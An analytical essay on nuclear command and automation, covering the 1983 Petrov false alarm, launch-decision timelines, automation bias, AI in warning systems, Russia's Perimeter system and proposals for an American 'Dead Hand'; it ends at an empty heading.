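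In April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have called on states not to develop or deploy weapons of mass destruction in space. The Russian delegation called the resolution hypocritical and proposed banning all weapons in space, arguing that the Americans and their allies opposed such a ban because they planned to put weapons there. Meink's announcement suggests that the Russians were at least partly right. But the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* accuses Russia of launching probable prototypes of anti-satellite weapons into low orbit in five different years since 2017, which gives reason to doubt that Russia sincerely supports a complete ban.

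Checking that a spacecraft has no warhead aboard is very difficult. The treaty allows states to visit one another's bases on the Moon, but it does not provide for inspecting objects in orbit. A separate convention requires states to register what they launch and describe its general function, but it sets no fixed deadline. The United States registered the X-37B's fifth flight a year after launch.

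Inspecting a spacecraft from a distance helps only a little in determining whether it carries a nuclear weapon. *China's secretive space plane caught on camera in incredible new photo* describes a 2024 image, taken by a commercial satellite from 90 km away, that shows the plane's open payload doors and another satellite docked to it. But a photograph cannot show whether a closed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector might, but only from very close. In a 1989 experiment on the Black Sea, Soviet scientists in a helicopter detected neutrons from a warhead aboard a cruiser at a range of tens of metres. An inspecting satellite that came that close to a military spacecraft would look like an attacker.

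Inspectors could instead examine payloads before launch, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1988. This would be technically much easier, but governments would have to show rivals the spy satellites they most want to hide, and no state has agreed to it.

### Endurance without cover

Saalman's summary groups space planes with drones and underwater vehicles because their long endurance is supposed to help them survive an attack. The X-37B has stayed up longer than any aircraft, and it landed on a runway after each of its seven completed missions.

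But staying in orbit for a long time protects a vehicle only if the enemy has trouble finding it, and vehicles in low orbit are hard to hide. Amateurs with telescopes and cameras track the X-37B. When its seventh mission went into an unusual and secret orbit, one of them found it within about two months. A military with radars should do better. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from land, sea or air. A state that moved its hard-to-find warheads into orbit because it feared a first strike would make them fairly easy to track.

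Accidents would also be harder to contain. An aircraft that loses power comes down within minutes, usually near its route. A spacecraft that lost control at 400 km might circle for a year or so before air drag brought it down somewhere under its orbit, and nobody could choose where. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

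Space planes are therefore the weakest of the forecast's three candidates. Arming them with nuclear weapons in orbit would break a treaty that drones and underwater vehicles would not, a useful force would need dozens of them, and neither country that flies one has announced or visibly tested a nuclear role for it. They are more likely to add to nuclear risk by approaching other satellites. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) finds that more countries are interested in space planes and that these can operate close to other objects in orbit. On its seventh mission, the X-37B climbed past 36,000 km, the altitude of the American satellites that detect missile launches. A rival's space plane could do the same, and if one approached those satellites during a crisis, American officers might have to decide whether the rival was trying to blind them before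 an attack.

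## The 1983 false alarm and AI under time pressure

A warning satellite can cause a crisis by signalling a launch that has not happened, even without interference from a rival. A Soviet satellite did so on 26 September 1983. The incident concerns the information people receive from machines before anyone has ordered a launch, rather than the delivery of warheads.

Soviet early-warning radars could detect American missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most about 15 minutes of warning. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union hoped to double this warning time with Oko ("eye"), a group of satellites designed to detect the heat of missile exhaust over American launch sites. Oko officially entered service in December 1982. Nine months later, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the night shift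 at its control centre south of Moscow, standing in for a sick colleague.

### What the satellite reported

Shortly after midnight a siren went off. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, 'The Man Who Saved the World,' Dies at 77* (2017) quotes an interview in which Petrov recalled sitting for a few seconds in front of a big red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer had reported one American missile. Within minutes it had reported five, enough to change the message to a "missile attack" warning. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

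Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that a long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But the date was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight at the satellite one after another, with the computer counting each reflection as a launch.

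The explanation that clouds caused the false alarm is partly a guess, but other evidence supports it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

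### Why Petrov called it false

Petrov's job was to check the alarm and report his assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning army, and he could not launch anything. The next levels above the headquarters were the command centre of the Air Defence Forces and then the General Staff, which could contact the country's leaders.

His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Nobody could see a missile in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Accounts differ on how much this proved. Chatham House writes that poor weather ruled out a visual check and readings from other satellites matched the warning, while Podvig writes only that the visual check did not confirm the warning.

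Petrov reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. He believed that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. No radar had confirmed the launches. He knew that Oko was new and gave false alarms, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he did not think a rating that high was possible under those conditions.

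Some of these reasons were better than others. The lack of radar contact meant little in the first minutes, since real missiles would still have been below the horizon. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence, but it was not conclusive, because Soviet leaders feared a limited strike aimed at killing them. Petrov's most useful knowledge was probably that the computer program was new and had made mistakes before, which the program had no way of taking into account.

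### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

Popular accounts credit Petrov with saving the world, and Chatham House thinks the alarm could very easily have led to retaliation. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks retaliation was extremely unlikely. He argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. It had considered the idea around 1970 and rejected it in favour of absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived.

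In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels that would carry the order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig concludes that even if everyone had believed the satellite warning, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command.

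He also doubts that the alarm had to pass through Petrov to reach the General Staff. The first alarm apparently went there automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that its officers were preparing to act on this one.

Podvig's case is persuasive, but it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are public. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on warning, and that in the early 1980s it was moving towards launching during an attack, though still only after the first explosions. A preliminary command would also have carried some risk, because under the arrangements around Perimeter it would have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch in certain conditions. Petrov's good judgment helped, but the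 plan to wait for explosions probably offered more protection than any single officer could.

### Other false alarms

Several other false alarms began with exercise or test data. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every command centre above him received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. In March 1979 another Soviet site treated a missile used for calibration as a real attack.

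The United States also had a false alarm in November 1979, when training data showing a large Soviet attack appeared on its warning screens. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to the next stage, a missile attack conference. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false numbers of incoming missiles on American displays.

In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Podvig doubts this and cites evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only afterwards.

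People recognized all these alarms as false in time. The record is biased, however, because few people would have survived to study a false alarm that led to a nuclear war.

### How much time leaders have

Petrov only had to give an opinion, but in a country that plans to launch on warning, the president has to decide whether to launch in roughly the time that Petrov spent checking his equipment. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, gives a timetable for a Russian intercontinental missile attack on the United States. The last column below shows what would happen if the missiles took 15 minutes to arrive and the American procedure ran at the same pace.

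| Step | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Officers contact the president and advisers | Minutes 4 to 9 | Minutes 4 to 5 |
| A commander explains the options | Minutes 9 to 10 | No time |
| Radars confirm the attack | Minutes 10 to 15 | Depends on the radar's location |
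| The president considers what to do | Minutes 10 to 17 | Less than a minute |
| The president gives the order | Minute 17 | Minute 5 |
| The Pentagon's war room sends the message | Minutes 18 to 20 | Minutes 6 to 8 |
| Missile crews check it and prepare to launch | Minutes 20 to 22 | Minutes 8 to 10 |
| ICBMs leave their silos | Minutes 22 to 27 | Minutes 10 to 15 |
| The first enemy warheads land | Minutes 27 to 30 | Minute 15 |

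In Blair's timetable, the president has about seven minutes to think after the briefing. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best, while a brief published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an estimate of at most twelve. The estimates depend on how long officers take to rule out a false alarm and how late the last missile can safely leave.

The 15-minute case is mainly a Russian problem. Podvig (2006) wrote in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that American submarines could fire from close enough to reach Russia in about 15 minutes or less, while Russian submarines did not patrol near the American coast and their missiles would need about 25 minutes. Russia might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 10 minutes before impact. Podvig concluded that Russia could not rely on launching on warning in peacetime. Russia's official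 doctrine has mentioned the option since 2020, but he thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

The time pressure is also partly a choice, because a president willing to lose the American ICBMs could wait. Only the ICBMs have to be launched before Russian warheads arrive. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed on the United States, and bombers attack hours later.

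### Strategic time pressure

Saalman's 2019 volume describes an argument about strategic time pressure that starts from deadlines like these. Missiles fired from nearby, or hypersonic weapons that radars detect late, leave less time to respond. AI may also help an enemy find targets and plan attacks faster. A government that fears losing its weapons before it can decide will look for delays to remove, and people cause most of the delays it can control. So it automates attack detection, then assessment, then the choice of options. Its rivals see this and do the same. Eventually the leader is approving a recommendation that nobody has had time to check, and the government begins to see that approval as another delay to remove.

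Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian analyst who suspected that the X-37B would carry lasers, predicts that humans will eventually leave the decision to AI.

History gives some support to a milder version of this. Blair (2007) described much of the American and Russian decision process as "quasi-automatic", like going to war by checklist. A president who picks from a prepared list after a few minutes' thought has already handed much of the decision to planners, though not to software.

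The last step, from recommending to deciding, is the weakest part of the argument. Leaders were already under time pressure in 1968, when a history from the American bomber and missile command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. More than half a century later, the American president still decides. The Soviet Union had even less time, and it mainly planned to retaliate later. It built Perimeter as a backup in case its leaders were killed, but the system would not have sped up a decision by leaders who were still alive. A state with weapons that can survive an attack can choose to wait, so the argument applies best to the insecure states that Horowitz and colleagues expect to be more willing to automate.

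Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer conferences with more people. In Blair's timetable, eight minutes pass between the first detection and the president's briefing. If software halved that, the president would have eleven minutes instead of seven. But software could not make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner or make the ICBMs leave their silos faster.

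The extra minutes would help only if someone used them to question the warning. If the same software had raised the alarm, classified it as genuine and drawn up the options, a president with eleven minutes might have no more independent evidence than one with seven. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the further problem that nobody could easily check the software's reasoning. Petrov, by contrast, could doubt his computer partly because he knew how it worked.

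### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very good warning system will be wrong most of the time if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows why:

chance that an alarm is real = (chance of an attack × chance of detecting it) ÷ chance of any alarm

Suppose a country expects one attack per million days, or about one every 2,700 years. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Over a million days there would be about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ 1,000.99, or about 0.1 per cent. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would be only 10, and the chance would rise to 0.99 ÷ 10.99, or about 9 per cent. Raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change either figure.

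These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack, and it changes over time. The last two rows below assume a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 1,000.

| Chance of an attack per day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One per 1,000 days | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One per 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One per 1,000 days | 50% |
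| 1 in 1,000 | One per 100,000 days | 99% |

The same alarm from the same machine can therefore deserve very different responses, depending on what is happening in the world. Someone has to supply that context, and in a crisis they may misjudge it. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis because of cyberattacks or unusual military activity.

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree helps a great deal if their errors are independent. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm once every 1,000 days, both would do so on the same day about once every million days. An alarm from both would then have about a 50% chance of being real, even in calm times. The rule does not help if the error enters after the sensors, as it did when training data appeared on the American screens in 1979.

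The real number of false signals was once much higher than in the example. The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack in the United States from 1977 through 1984, or about seven a day. More than 5 per cent were serious enough to need a second look. Officers dismissed nearly all of them quickly, which suggests much of the system's reliability came from the people in it.

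### Too few attacks to learn from

A machine-learning program for missile warning would have many examples of rocket exhaust, because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. It would also have a growing record of things that look like exhaust. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had gained an "enviable database of natural phenomena" since Petrov's alarm. But the program would have no examples of a real nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another.

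Engineers can simulate attacks, but a program trained on simulations learns what its designers think an attack would look like. If they assume, as Petrov did, that an attack would involve hundreds of missiles, the program may dismiss a smaller one. If they include small attacks, it may mistake five reflections from clouds for missiles. Oko's first autumn equinox in official service was in September 1983, so a program trained only on data from Oko's earlier months in service would have had no example of that season's light.

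Rare errors are also hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm per 100,000 days, its owners would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They could run recorded data through the program much faster, but the recordings would contain only conditions that had already occurred. Even less data is public, so *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) relies on limited figures for American warning conferences, mostly from 1977 to 1983.

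### Experiments on automation bias

Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Most of the experimental evidence on this bias comes from outside nuclear forces.

In 1998 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues published a study of 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automatic display falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed the engine running normally. Every pilot who received the false warning shut the engine down. Afterwards many of them remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

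In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 80 students monitored instruments in a simple simulated flight, some with a computer that told them when to act. The computer was usually right, but sometimes it missed an event or gave wrong advice. When it missed an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, the students using it followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable.

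Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, and Lauren Kahn studied a military task with a much larger group. In their study, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

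None of these experiments reproduces a nuclear alarm. A pilot who wrongly shuts down one engine can usually land on another, so obeying a doubtful warning is often sensible, whereas an officer who has to report a nuclear attack has strong reasons to hesitate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects automation bias to be worse in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress, but he does not cite an experiment with nuclear officers.

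One accident in the mid-1970s came close to being such an experiment. A technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks Soviet operators were sceptical because their equipment was often unreliable.

In his 2006 article, Podvig argues that a more reliable system can be more dangerous. American officers trust their warning system, so they might not question a false but credible alarm. Such alarms may be rarer than in Russia, but the overall chance of a mistaken launch could be higher. He also warns against repairing the Russian system all at once, because operators would gain confidence in it before they had learned its faults.

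The Bayes example illustrates his point. With one false alarm per 100,000 days, an officer would almost certainly never see one in a whole career. Outside a crisis, about ten alarms in eleven would still be false, but the officer would have no experience to suggest this. If AI made warning systems much more accurate, more officers would be in this position. Training with convincing false alarms could help, although the accidents of 1978 and 1979 show that training data can itself cause false alarms.

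### AI in American warning and command systems

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts the rule-based software already used in missile warning as AI. By this definition, AI has been part of nuclear command for decades. The paper argues that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning people can predict and check.

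Their clearest example of a newer tool is Pathfinder, used at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian organization that warns of attacks from air and space. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, civilian and commercial sensors that NORAD previously had to view in separate systems. It has helped operators assess threats faster, but that is still some way from judging whether a nuclear attack has begun.

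Most other uses that officials describe are proposals. At a 2025 conference, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI should find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). AI would do this after the decision to launch. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and plan upgrades.

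In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said he would like AI to help him offer a president options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He also wanted it to process intelligence and keep track of his forces, but said it must never make the decision. The options a president sees strongly influence what the president chooses, however, so using AI to prepare them needs more scrutiny than using it to schedule repairs.

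All these officials promised to keep a human in the loop, but Neuman described the human's job rather narrowly, as making sure that the transmitted data are right. Petrov did much more than that, because his data had reached him correctly and he still had to decide that the computer had misinterpreted them.

Sources disagree about how far the plans go. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in September 2025 there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Yet Cotton had told the Senate in March that his command saw opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Shanahan is referring to newer kinds and Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs. Even so, Cotton's statement is at least some evidence of intent.

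Hays describes a practical obstacle in 2026. The infrared satellites that would probably detect an attack first have passed a strict certification process for nuclear use. Newer networks combine data from many satellites of varying quality, some of them commercial, and the military is deploying them faster than it can settle how to certify them. It also hasn't settled how to certify machine-learning tools that would merge the data or support decisions. The certification rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell how close any such tool is to approval. No public evidence shows that machine learning decides whether the United States is under nuclear attack.

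Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing in *War on the Rocks* in January 2024, judged that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority for militaries than other uses. Officials' disclosures since then are consistent with this. But AI could still affect a launch decision from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan gives the example of an intelligence assessment that is written with the help of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and later used in nuclear planning. The president and the commanders might not know that AI had shaped the assessment, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

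## Perimeter and proposals for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders before they could order a launch. The system entered service in January 1985. A state can keep hundreds of missiles through a surprise attack and still fail to retaliate if nobody with the authority to launch them is alive or in contact. Software that helps officers assess a warning does not solve this problem, because it still leaves the launch order to the country's leaders.

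### How the order would reach the missiles

*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes a process that began when Soviet leaders, warned of an attack, issued the preliminary command to open the channels for a launch order. The command centres then waited for the order from the central command post. If it never came, a reserve post could issue it only if the post had lost contact with the leadership and had positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

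Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff, gave more detail in a 2009 interview with *Wired*, which IEEE Spectrum summarized in *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. In Yarynich's account, a senior official would switch the system on in a crisis, and it would monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one, it would check the lines to the General Staff. If they still worked, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If the lines were dead, authority to launch would pass immediately to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, says there were three of these officers.

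These officers would receive the authority to launch but very little information. They would know that there had been a nuclear explosion and that nobody in Moscow was answering, but they might not know who had attacked or whether anyone was negotiating a ceasefire.

If they decided to retaliate, they would launch command missiles, which carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. These would fly over the country, sending the launch order and codes directly to missile silos and, in later versions, to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Surviving silo-based missiles would then launch automatically, without their crews going through the usual procedures. That removes people who might notice a mistake, as most Soviet command centres did when they received the erroneous alert order in the mid-1970s. The United States also kept a few missiles with radio transmitters from the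 1960s until 1991, but these sent the order to crews, who still had to carry it out.

The Soviet Union tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993) describes how American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart that day and took them for an ordinary test. By most later accounts, the first was a command missile whose signal launched the second.

### A list of rules

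Nothing in these accounts requires machine learning. The logic fits on one line:

launch order = preliminary command given AND nuclear explosion detected AND contact with leaders lost AND duty officers agree

Each of the first three conditions is either true or false, and engineers can set sensor thresholds, such as a radiation level, by hand. Perimeter is therefore rule-based automation. A fully automatic version would only have to drop the last condition, so it would not need AI either.

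### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Former Soviet officials gave conflicting answers to this question, most of them in interviews with an American defence contractor in the early 1990s.

| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin (1992) | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system existed. Once someone activated it in a crisis, light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger an automatic launch of all missiles |
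| Andrian Danilevich (1992) | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered the idea and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev (1993) | Defence adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee | A system with sensors was working by the early 1980s, but people had to activate it and it was not completely automatic |
| Viktor Surikov (1993) | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |
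| Valery Yarynich (2009) | Former colonel who worked on Perimeter | Officers in a bunker would make the final decision |

Korobushin thus described a system as real that Surikov said he had helped to stop. Some of the confusion may come from the word "automatic". Blair wrote in 1993 that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were killed. Podvig's explanation is that individual missiles could leave their silos without action by their crews, which is different from a machine giving the order. Blair later called the system semi-automatic.

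The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a document from 1985, the year it entered service. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published in 2006 on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reproduces part of it. In the document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department responsible for military industry, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He would hardly have complained about this if Perimeter had already worked that way.

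The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarizes Podvig's account of a version of Perimeter with a timer, which planners had also considered. After leaders activated the system, the command missiles would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The planners dropped the idea because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process. The timer could not have distinguished a broken communications link from the loss of the government. Poseidon's designers face the same problem in deciding what it should do if it receives no signal.

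Soviet officials considered full automation, but strong evidence indicates that they did not put it into operation. How completely they rejected it is less clear. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that the ability to run in automatic mode had existed in the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the command missiles and the second to the wider command system. The Soviet Union may have been able to remove its officers from the process but chosen not to.

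### The mountain in the Urals

In September 2026, news reports claimed that Russia had reactivated Perimeter. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) came from a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Podvig notes that the Dossier Center's own story avoided calling the system reactivated. The reporters examined about 2.5 million Russian documents and public records. The Insider reports that they traced some 20,000 tonnes of steel to Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable.

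Podvig accepts that Russia has greatly upgraded the site but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. The Dossier Center found a poster on the history of the military unit there that dates the start of construction to 1982. Object 1335 is only one of several reserve command posts, some of them airborne.

The purchases show how much Russia built, but not who or what gives a launch order. For that, the reports rely on retired officers. A colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. Major General Viktor Khalin, who took part in the upgrade, has written that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, machines do part of the work and a person confirms the result, while in automatic mode, nobody has to act again after activation. Khalin is in a position to know, but he also has reason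 to make a deterrent he helped build sound formidable. He was describing what the equipment can do, which is no evidence that Russia operates it that way.

Podvig doubts that the difference between the two modes matters much in such a bunker. If an officer's only job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the lock would do the same thing. That is true of an officer who follows instructions exactly, but an officer can also wait another hour, try another radio or remember that a sensor failed last winter. Podvig cites Petrov and the ignored alert order as cases of people behaving sensibly. The strength of this safeguard depends on whether the officers' orders allow them to question the signal. Podvig is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when software assesses the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

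The reasons for the upgrade are also uncertain. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a Russian government newspaper, quotes the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis as saying that Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. It also quotes a Norwegian military lecturer who connects the work with America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. But the United States first used its largest bunker-busters there in June 2025, years after purchases for Object 1335 peaked in 2020 and 2021. Podvig does not see the project as paranoid, since any nuclear force needs a command system that can survive an attack.

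### Why it might calm a crisis

Perimeter's designers claimed that it made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article, in which Yarynich and the writer Aleksandr Zheleznyakov explain that it was supposed to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who receives an uncertain warning fears two mistakes: launching at a false alarm, or waiting and dying before giving the order. Perimeter makes the second mistake less serious, because someone will still be able to retaliate if the attack proves real. The leader can therefore activate the system and wait, and nothing will be launched if no warheads arrive.

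This fits the Soviet plan to absorb an attack before retaliating, which Podvig dates to the early 1970s. That plan was credible only if the order to retaliate could still get through after the attack.

Perimeter protects the launch order, however, but not the weapons, so leaders who expected to lose nearly all their missiles on the ground would still have a reason to launch early. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which it did in 2019. The claim that Perimeter has a calming effect also rests on the word of people who worked on the system or wrote admiringly about it. No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader holding back in a crisis because of Perimeter.

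### Why it might not

The system's three automatic conditions make a false trigger unlikely in peacetime. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut the telephone lines, but it would not produce radiation. But one real event could meet two conditions at once. If a single nuclear weapon exploded in Moscow after leaders had activated the system, the sensors would detect it and the lines to the General Staff might fail. The cause could be an American attack, an accident with a Russian warhead, or an attack by another country. The rules contain no test for who was responsible. The version that the Soviet Union operated left that judgment to three officers in a bunker, whom an automatic version would remove.

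Activation is risky in itself. Leaders would issue the preliminary command when they were most afraid, and a failure in the communications network would then matter far more than before. Belyakov's plan to notify the adversary would have added to the risk, because the adversary might have taken the notice as a sign of preparation for an attack.

Secrecy also weakened Perimeter as a deterrent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) that a device that guarantees retaliation cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. Perimeter became widely known only in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders, who knew about it, but for most of its early life it can have done little to discourage an American attack.

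The equipment also ages. Sensors in such a system may be in place for decades to detect an event that has never happened, and engineers have had no nuclear explosion of their own to check them against since the last Soviet test in 1990. A sensor that has failed unnoticed may prevent retaliation, while one that gives false readings removes one of the few barriers to a mistaken launch. But Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly on modernizing the system, and the work at Object 1335 suggests that it still is.

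### The proposal for an American system

The best-known proposal for an American equivalent of Perimeter is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), an article by the nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They base their case on shrinking warning time. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. An American president might then have no time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it.

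Lowther and McGiffin consider three other options. The United States could invest in a stronger second strike, for example by moving its ICBMs by road and rail, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, an option they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little warning and became willing to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin believe that similar pressure produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

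Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. Their argument is more tentative than its title. They admit that AI often fails and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way another program learned the board game Go. They conclude that their main concern is the loss of decision time, whichever option the country chooses.

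About five years later, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* was less tentative and gave their revised design, which has two modes. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the response itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary, which is almost exactly what Belyakov had proposed in 1985.

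Several algorithms of different design would examine the same data, and a human would step in if they disagreed. This would reduce false alarms, but the algorithms would also disagree about some real attacks. If three algorithms each recognized 95 per cent of real attacks and their errors were independent, all three would recognize the same attack only about 86 per cent of the time. The other attacks would go to a person, who would have even less time than before. If the designers trained all three algorithms on the same simulated attacks, the algorithms' errors would not be independent, and all three might be wrong at once.

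Lowther and McGiffin write that their system avoids giving AI the authority to make decisions, since the president has already chosen the responses. But in automatic mode, software would decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled. Suppose a president had chosen one response to a strike on missile silos and a far larger one to a strike on cities. Some American missile fields are near towns, so a warhead aimed at a base might appear to be heading for a town. The rule the program used to pick the closest scenario could then determine which response was launched and how many people died.

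### The replies

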